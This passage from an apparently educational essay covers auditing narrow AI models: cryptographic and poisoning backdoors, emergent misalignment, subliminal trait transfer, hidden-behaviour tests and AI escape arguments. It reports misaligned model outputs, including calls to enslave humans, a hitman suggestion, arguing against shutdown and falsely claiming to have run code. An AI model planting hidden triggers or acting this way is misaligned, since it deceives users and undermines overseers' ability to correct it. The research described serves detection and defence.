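The bank would probably test the model on past applications, but these would almost never contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular pattern of 40 binary digits, and each pattern is equally likely in an honest application. Each application then has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of containing it, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. A test on a million applications would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Testing for ordinary adversarial examples might not help either, because the trigger can depend on a key that only the company has.

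### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Let h be an honestly trained model and D any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in polynomial time,

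|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power, so in practice the test would do no better than guessing.

The theorem's scope depends on what the examiner can see. If the examiner can only submit inputs and read outputs, a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in a model trained by any procedure. This result assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. The supplier adds a step that checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. Someone who read the model's code might notice this step, but could not feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

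If the examiner can also see the training data and every weight, the theorem covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The supplier uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that determine the first layer. The proof for one kind of network assumes that no efficient method can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in the worst case. The proof for the other assumes that none can detect a particular sparse pattern hidden in random data.

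Large modern networks have many layers, so this second result does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor in all of them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later ones. In these networks, an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell a tampered model from a clean one. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets its owner find very different inputs that receive almost the same output, which could hide a dangerous case among harmless ones.

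Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor's owner therefore has no special power over the model, even though the backdoor may be undetectable.

### Do the assumptions still stand?

The lattice assumption came under new scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic published results from an internal AI model. They included a faster method for a future quantum computer to attack certain *structured* lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic rules. Several encryption standards use such lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, the method needs vastly more computation against those standards than earlier attacks, which are already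 far from practical.

The 2022 theorem relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG says that some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for using them in cryptography. The theorem's assumption therefore still appeared sound at the start of December. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced separate weaknesses on December 5. These could change this assessment if they affect unstructured lattices. The signature-based backdoor is less exposed because it needs only some one-way function, which need not be based on lattices.

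### Backdoors that an examiner can reconstruct

Many attackers have less control over training than the theorem assumes. They may only be able to *poison* the training data, for example by mislabeling examples that contain a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot hide the rule for what counts as a trigger the way a cryptographic key can.

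If training on m labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, the training procedure is a way to learn the trigger from m examples. A defender with the same number of examples can therefore run the same procedure and recover an approximate rule for the trigger. An attacker cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. Experiments with four language models were consistent with this argument.

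The defender still needs examples correctly labelled as triggered or not. A bank that has never seen a triggered loan application cannot supply the triggered ones, and access to the model's weights does not necessarily provide them. The proof also does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training or written directly into the weights, as in the 2022 constructions.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

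Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people can wash germs off their hands without first seeing them. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random.

Suppose someone needs 20 + 30 and suspects that an attacker has corrupted the program's answer to that question. They pick a random number, such as 7, and ask the program for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two results, 27 + 23. The program never receives the question 20 + 30. If each answer is correct 85 percent of the time, all three are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

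Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar method can correct a model's prediction when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. The defender asks the model for predictions on random inputs that look like ordinary cases, then combines them to work out the answer for the case in question. An attacker who corrupted only a few cases cannot influence many of these predictions. They have another method for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

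These conditions apply to the true answers, not the suspect model, so an attacker cannot break them by tampering with the model. But the defender has to know that the task satisfies them, and no method of this kind can work for every task. A loan decision might be close to a simple formula, but the relation between an X-ray's pixels and a diagnosis probably is not. The proofs seriously challenge the claim that an undetectable backdoor must be permanent, but they do not yet provide a general tool for cleaning neural networks.

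Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can disable a trigger that depends on a small change, but an attacker who knows about this defence can design a trigger that uses larger changes. Further training may not help either, because the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same and standard training leaves its weights unchanged.

A customer who distrusts the supplier can specify the training data and method, supply the random numbers, and require a mathematical proof that the supplier used all three. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the approach is hard to apply if the customer is also paying for the supplier's expertise in designing the model.

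### Malicious code in a model file

A trained backdoor changes a model's answers, but a downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malicious code that attacks the computer opening it. Some file formats allow such code to run as soon as a user loads the model. Others, such as SafeTensors, prevent this by storing the weights without code, but they do not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

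Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process and records what it does to the computer, such as reading private files or connecting to an outside address. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face (about 1 in 2,600). One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days it was online before the scan found it.

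Most other scanners look for suspicious commands in a file without running it. Four of them caught 29, 56, 80 and 93 percent of the 41 models. PickleScan, which caught 56 percent, is part of Hugging Face's own screening. The comparison may make ModelShield look better than it is, because it leaves out any malicious files that ModelShield missed.

In a separate test on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones, ModelShield raised no false alarms but flagged only 47 of the 84. Of the 37 it did not flag, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, many of them only printing a message. Nine needed software or an operating system that the test environment lacked, four crashed or were incomplete, and one was mislabelled. PickleScan caught 79 of the 84 but also flagged 16 harmless files. The two tools work best together, since PickleScan can find code that has not yet run and ModelShield can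 recognise harmful behaviour in unfamiliar code.

The figure of 41 is therefore a minimum for the models scanned, and it does not measure how many had trained backdoors. A model that opens safely and makes no suspicious connections could still approve every loan application that contains a secret pattern.

### Turning a system to the opposite purpose

A model that can recognise danger well enough to avoid it can also help someone look for it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a commercial system that proposes new medicines. The system normally penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including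 some known chemical weapons, though the researchers made none of them.

Better toxicity predictions make the system more useful for finding both safe medicines and poisons, so a higher score on a held-out test may mean greater danger. This trait does not come from a fault in training. An examiner has to ask what the system could do if someone reversed its objective, and who could change that objective.

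Sceptics have good reason to object to treating the 40,000 molecules as 40,000 weapons. Someone would still have to make the substance, which takes skill, equipment and materials that governments may control, and then find a way to use it. Many computer-generated designs would also turn out to be impossible to make or less harmful than predicted. The objection is weaker for people who already have the skills and equipment, because a new design might help them avoid controls based on lists of known substances.

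Defenders can also intervene when a design is turned into a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for sequences linked to dangerous proteins, but AI design tools can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that might keep a harmful function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report that existing screening software missed many of these redesigned sequences. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers to improve it, and the updated tools caught about 97 percent of the sequences judged most likely to keep their original function.

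The researchers estimated this likelihood by computer and did not make the proteins, so they don't know how many of the remaining 3 percent would work as weapons. The repairs also work only at companies that screen their orders and install the updates.

Restricting every scientific model that might have a harmful use would block much useful research. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should concentrate on capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test for them before a model's release. Testing before release is especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot recall the copies if they later discover a dangerous use.

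## Testing general models that were fine-tuned for a narrow task

The pneumonia networks of 1997 took in 46 findings and put out one number, so they could do harm only through that number. Many newer products do an equally narrow job with a far more general system. A company takes a large language model, trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples of one job, such as answering questions about insurance claims. The fine-tuned model can still write code, give medical advice and argue about politics, and the fine-tuning changes weights that it uses for all of these.

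A held-out test of a model fine-tuned for insurance claims contains further questions about insurance claims, so it cannot show how the fine-tuning changed the model's behavior on other tasks. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) shows that those changes can be large, and notes that narrow fine-tuning is common in industry.

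### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests, as the researchers expected.

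They then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it said that AIs should enslave humans or suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer is usually counted as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

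In one control, the researchers trained models in the same way on secure code. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause misalignment. In another, they trained models on the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class on security. These models did not become misaligned either, so the code alone cannot be the cause. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this second result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters, because code that secretly endangers the user implies a malicious author. A referee in the journal's review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, offered a less anthropomorphic explanation, that the harmless wording of the request anchors the model's behaviour. The second control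 is consistent with both explanations.

The misalignment can also take the form of a backdoor. In another experiment, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word.

Developers cannot easily avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tested copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps. Misalignment began to grow after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the task.

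### Why the broad change is easier to learn

When a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice, the examples fit both a narrow rule (give bad answers about medicine) and a broad one (give bad answers). The data don't determine which rule the model learns, so something else must explain why training so often produces the broad one. In a preregistered survey, experts failed to predict this result, which is called emergent misalignment.

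Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the two solutions. They first looked for the broad solution inside the model by averaging its internal numbers over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then taking the difference. In a model with 14 billion weights, the difference was a list of 5,120 numbers, which defines a direction in the space of internal states. Adding this direction to a normal model made it give misaligned answers, and removing it from a misaligned model largely restored normal behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice had learned nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

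They then forced a model to learn the narrow rule. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work, so they penalised changes in the model's behaviour on those subjects:

total loss = loss on the bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

It is 0 if the fine-tuned model gives every possible continuation the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows as the two models' probabilities differ more. The number λ sets how much this counts. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice and stayed normal elsewhere, so a narrow solution exists that ordinary training doesn't find.

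Soligo and colleagues measured three differences that help explain why:

- The broad solution is more efficient. For a given size of change to the weights, it reduces the loss on the training examples more.
- It is more stable. When the researchers disturbed both solutions slightly, the loss rose less for the broad one.
- It has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text of the kind it first learned from.

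Efficiency matters because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and moves in small steps, so it tends to reach a nearby solution first. The broad rule is more efficient, plausibly because the starting model already distinguishes good answers from bad ones in general. The broad rule only has to shift that distinction, while the narrow rule also has to specify when the shift applies.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a better solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere, which is consistent with this account. The account is still an explanation after the fact. In slides for a talk on their work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures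 can predict how a new model will generalise.

A developer can also use this penalty as a safeguard, but it protects only the subjects the developer includes in it, and it leaves the bad medical advice in place.

### How large is the effect?

Published rates vary widely. The table compares the GPT-4o result with a replication in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) and an experiment with harmless data in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026). The pre-registered questions are those Betley and colleagues fixed in advance.

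| Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Pre-registered | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | Complying with harmful requests | Pre-registered | 5.2% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | Insecure code | Eight selected | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Eight selected | 18% to 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music | Eight selected | 5.9% |
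| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless answers that mention excrement | Eight selected | 4.5% |

Betley and colleagues had argued that emergent misalignment differs from "jailbreaking", in which fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests. A commenter on the replication pointed out that the two kinds of model, shown in the second and third rows, were about equally misaligned on the pre-registered questions. The commenter also argued that the rates in the fifth row are high because the training data resemble the test, since both consist of a person asking for advice in plain English. On this view, misalignment spreads easily between similar tasks but only weakly from code to conversation.

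One of the replication's researchers answered that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to advising someone to murder their husband is a large jump, even if both are advice. The two sides mostly disagreed about what "broad" means. Turner and colleagues did check that the misaligned answers were not just similar to the training data, and 90 percent of those from the model trained on sports advice were not about sport. All nine models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, became misaligned to some degree.

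The format of questions and answers also affects how often these models give misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues found that models did so more often when asked to answer in Python code, even models that had seemed normal. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666. The resulting model was most misaligned when the researchers worded their questions like its training examples.

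The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the rate for one set ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 27 percent if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42 percent if it counted as misaligned. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, removed this problem.

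Their results with harmless data, in the last two rows, are the more serious challenge, because a rate of 5 percent, which some researchers have reported for harmful data, could come from fine-tuning on almost anything unusual. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small model on ordinary public datasets and found that many of the answers marked as misaligned were not misaligned. For example, a model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story. When they told the judge what the model had been trained on and asked it to leave out such cases, very little misalignment remained. One of the original researchers replied that a single unrelated question is enough to show that the effect exists, but agreed that comparing its strength between models requires much more care.

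Claims that a misaligned model has been repaired are also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

The best controlled comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

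Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model misbehaves every time. The average over all datasets and behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained models on the same requests with good answers, and in these controls the average was close to zero. The effect is therefore real in many models, and the harmful answers cause it.

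The effect is not universal. The two newest models changed least, with averages of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method left part of its unusual design untouched. Gemma still shifted by 0.425 in deception, despite its low average. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

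They also put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to the same models. The scores tracked the overall size of the change well (a correlation of 0.84) but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. After training on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models scored an average of zero on these questions, even though the training had increased discrimination by 0.18. An examiner who relied on these questions alone would have passed those models.

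### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the training data could see that they were bad, but in *subliminal learning*, one model passes a trait to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work the next year in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their experiment has four steps.

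1. Give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that does not fit a strict format. The filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls.
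4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) defines success as a rise in the probability of the teacher's trait z when someone asks the student a question q about it:

P(z | q) after fine-tuning > P(z | q) before

Students trained on the numbers became more likely to name owls. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when they used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. The trait can also be harmful. In *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Hughes reports that a student can pick up violent tendencies from data that never mention violence.

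This matters for narrow products because developers often use one model to write the training examples for another. If the model that writes a company's insurance examples has a bad trait, the examples could pass it on even if they are all correct.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that shows why a shared starting point helps. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the teacher and the student start from the same weights θ, and let the teacher's training have changed them by a small amount a. For some input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Ja. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

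b = η JᵀJa

The product of the two changes is

a · b = η ‖Ja‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ at all, and nothing in the argument depends on the subject of the input. If the teacher's change was a small step that made it better at some task, the student's step makes the student slightly better at that task too. With different starting weights the argument fails, because the difference between the two models' outputs mostly reflects where they started.

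Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They gave a small network one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, using only images of random noise. The student could then recognise more than half of real digits, although it had never seen one in training. A student with different starting weights could not do this.

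The theorem covers one small step in which the student copies the teacher's exact outputs. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps and uses text sampled from the teacher, so the theorem makes transfer plausible but does not guarantee it.

In the language-model experiments, transfer also mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Nature Asia gives the example of a trait passing from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a GPT-4.1 student, and notes that the researchers tested mainly simple traits, such as a favourite animal or tree. Using a different base model does not fully prevent transfer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work in which a trait passed between models of different designs through ordinary sentences, which suggests that the earlier failures were related to the use of numbers.

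### What carries the trait?

*Token entanglement* is one of several mechanisms that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some animals and numbers may be linked inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Training on those numbers would then make "owl" more likely. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that a "link" can mean at least four different things, and that one apparent pattern in Qwen models disappeared once the researchers compared only numbers that were the same length in tokens. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect of entanglement in number sequences, but does not claim that entanglement is the main way preferences are transmitted.

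Another proposal concerns *divergence tokens*, the tokens where teachers with different traits would write different things. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would continue most lists the same way and differ at only a few points. Earlier work found that training on these tokens alone preserves the transfer of the trait, and that leaving them out weakens it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more or less likely each token became when the teacher had the trait. In an average sequence, five tokens accounted for 67 percent of the total difference for a love of owls and 71 percent for malicious answers.

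*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) focuses on what the student learns. A *steering vector* is a fixed direction added to a model's internal numbers to change its behaviour, like the misalignment direction that Soligo and colleagues found. An instruction to love cats may act on the teacher in much the same way, and the student may learn to reproduce that internal change. This explanation is compatible with the one based on divergence tokens, which concerns where in the data the signal lies.

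Researchers disagree most sharply about how robust subliminal learning is. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA is responsible for the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned with an empty instruction, the trait became attached to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Switching on the added weights only at those markers reproduced the effect, and switching them off there removed it. Small changes to the surrounding text sometimes made the effect much larger or smaller. Emergent misalignment does not depend on LoRA, since Turner and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights, with a misalignment rate of 36 percent in one case.

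The dispute matters less to an examiner than it might seem, because many companies use LoRA and their products contain the same markers in training and in use. An effect that depends on these details is harder to predict, but it can still reach customers.

### Questions, comparisons and records

The examiner should first ask the fine-tuned model about things far from its task. The questions should cover many kinds of behaviour, and some should be repeated in the format of the training data, where misalignment tends to be stronger. The examiner should sample many answers to each question, because harmful ones may be rare. If 1 percent of answers are misaligned, it takes about 300 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that is (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

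The examiner should put the same questions to the starting model, because a harmful answer may reflect a habit the model had before fine-tuning. The report should give the raw rates as well as Δ, which is the rise divided by the largest rise possible. If deception rises from 60 to 80 percent of answers, Δ is 0.5, while a rise from 0 to 20 percent gives a Δ of 0.2. A matched control, trained on the same requests with good answers, shows whether the harm comes from the answers used in training or from fine-tuning in general.

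A drop in ability can be mistaken for a change in character. Ministral-3-14B, which shifted most in Domingues and colleagues' experiment, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. A model that gives dangerous advice about electricity because it can no longer analyze circuits correctly still needs fixing, but retraining it on better values would not help.

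None of this reveals a trait that appears only with an unknown trigger. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

Reading the training data does little to detect subliminal learning, so the examiner has to ask where the data came from. The developer should record which model wrote each part of the training set, what instructions and fine-tuning that model had received, and whether it shares a base model with the product. The record should go back more than one generation, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. If the teacher had a known fault, the examiner should also test the student for related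 faults, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that students often picked up traits similar to the teacher's. Many developers use internet data whose origin nobody recorded, and the examiner cannot complete this check for such data.

### Light fine-tuning as a test

If a model has a hidden behaviour, a little training should bring it out faster than it would teach the behaviour to a model that lacks it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. The examiner collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but allows only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. The score is

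R = (behaviour after training a fraction p) ÷ (behaviour after training all of them)

Almost any model will learn to misbehave if someone trains it to, so a high R means nothing by itself. The examiner has to compare it with the score of a similar model believed not to have the behaviour, or with the same model's score on unrelated behaviours.

Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one failed to mention obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Each model had a control that behaved well in all conditions. Ten standard attacks, such as starting the model's answer for it or asking it to play a character, did not distinguish the models from their controls. Training 5 percent of the weights distinguished all five, although the training examples contained no hint of the condition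 that triggered the misbehaviour.

Next they tried seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. This time the examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For instance, to test a model with hidden hostility to AI regulation, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid release. The method again separated the models from the original, most clearly when training included 10 to 20 percent of the added weights.

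The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5 percent of the weights were trained, R was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

The fraction of weights has to be right, because the model learns nothing with too few and every model learns everything with all of them. The best range differed between behaviours, and a model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished needed a larger fraction than most. The method failed to identify that model when the researchers compared the five models with one another instead of with their controls.

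Kane and colleagues do not know how often the test would miss a hidden behaviour or raise a false alarm. They chose AuditBench models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The examiner also needs to be able to fine-tune the model, and customers who only buy access to a product usually cannot. Above all, the examiner can write the examples only if they already suspect the behaviour. Even after a clear positive result, the examiner would not know what triggers the behaviour. They would know that a model tends to leave out warnings, for example, but not which customers would miss them.

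## Judging how far a narrow scope limits the harm

An examiner who finds or suspects a hidden trait has to judge how much harm it could do. People often assume that a system with only one job can do only a little. That depends on what the narrow scope limits, which might be

- the kinds of action the system can take,
- the number of people it affects,
- its ability to resist correction, or
- the effect of many copies failing in the same way.

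For a system that makes decisions about people, a rough estimate is

harm = people per month × share treated wrongly × harm to each × months until correction

Suppose a model decides which of 100,000 emergency patients a month can go home. It wrongly sends home 1 in 1,000, and 5 percent of those patients die as a result. That makes 5 deaths a month, or 120 if the hospitals take two years to notice. The model can only recommend admission or discharge, but it can cause this many deaths because a narrow job can still involve a large number of patients.

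### The case that a narrow scope protects

*Tool AI* is AI designed to stay a controllable instrument rather than act as an autonomous general agent. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes it as AI that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. He worries least about systems with only one of these features, such as an auction bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or the Go program AlphaGo (high capability). Systems with two of the features have more uses but carry more risk. He wants developers not to build systems with all three.

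Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. A chainsaw is, though it is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is. He wants people to make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants its developers to state the probability of a failure and justify the number. The justification could be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down, but so far this works only for simple properties of short programs. A proof also covers only the property it states, so proving that staff could switch off the pneumonia model would not have revealed its asthma rule.

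Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe" when asked whether people can manage powerful tools. Tools could give a malicious person the skills of a team of chemists, impersonate people on a large scale, or manipulate each user individually. He also acknowledges that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses, as KataGo did.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead consider what actions a system can take, whether it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is, which includes how much it knows. In their view, a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one prevents most of that danger. A narrow system lacks the necessary knowledge. One built to detect cancer may outperform any general model at that task, but it is unlikely to know how to hack a computer or persuade a guard to open a door.

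Bengio and colleagues suggest that a safe general system could produce training data for a narrow one, in a field chosen to leave out skills such as persuasion and hacking. Developers could then restrict the narrow system's actions to that field, such as driving a car. The researchers think this would give strong assurance that the system could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. They add that narrow agents might still collude, or find a way to create more capable versions of themselves.

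This argument is about escape, but many harms do not require a system to escape. A chess program has a goal by their definition, because it prefers winning to losing, but a model that only estimates probabilities does not. The pneumonia networks had no goals and took no actions, but acting on their estimates could still have killed people with asthma.

A narrow scope may also make harm easier to measure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this case using British policing. When developers define a task in advance, they can calculate how often the system is wrong, compare error rates between ethnic groups, and vary the inputs to see which ones matter. If the system produces only a risk score, it is clear where its contribution ends and an officer's responsibility begins. Findings about one face recognition system also help people judge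 others that do the same task. And because narrow systems require labelled data, money and specialists, organisations build few enough of them for auditors to keep up.

Relins and Birks state that none of this guarantees safety, and they point to the record of narrow AI in criminal justice. But they also write that with narrow AI, the definition of the task always settled what counted as a right answer. The healthcare cost model is a counterexample. Its task was precise and its errors were measurable, but the task was defined wrongly. The bounded output did help Obermeyer and colleagues find that fault, since they could compare patients with equal scores. This would have been harder with a system that wrote a paragraph about each patient.

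### Which actions the system can take

A narrow scope is most effective at limiting what a system can do, provided that someone enforces the limit. An examiner can list every output of a small system and work out what the worst one would do. A Go program's worst output would lose a game, while the emergency model's would send home a patient who then dies.

The list may grow, however. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition pushes developers to turn tools into agents, which act without waiting for a person. Part of the argument is about speed. If a person has to approve each step, then however fast the software becomes,

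greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original time that the person takes)

Suppose a trader's approval takes up half the time of each decision. Making the software ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no software improvement can make it more than twice as fast. To speed it up further, the firm has to remove the trader. Fast trading firms have therefore kept few people in the process. Gwern gives this as a reason why staff at one such firm, Knight Capital, could not easily step in before a software fault caused heavy losses.

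The person may also stop adding anything. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense.

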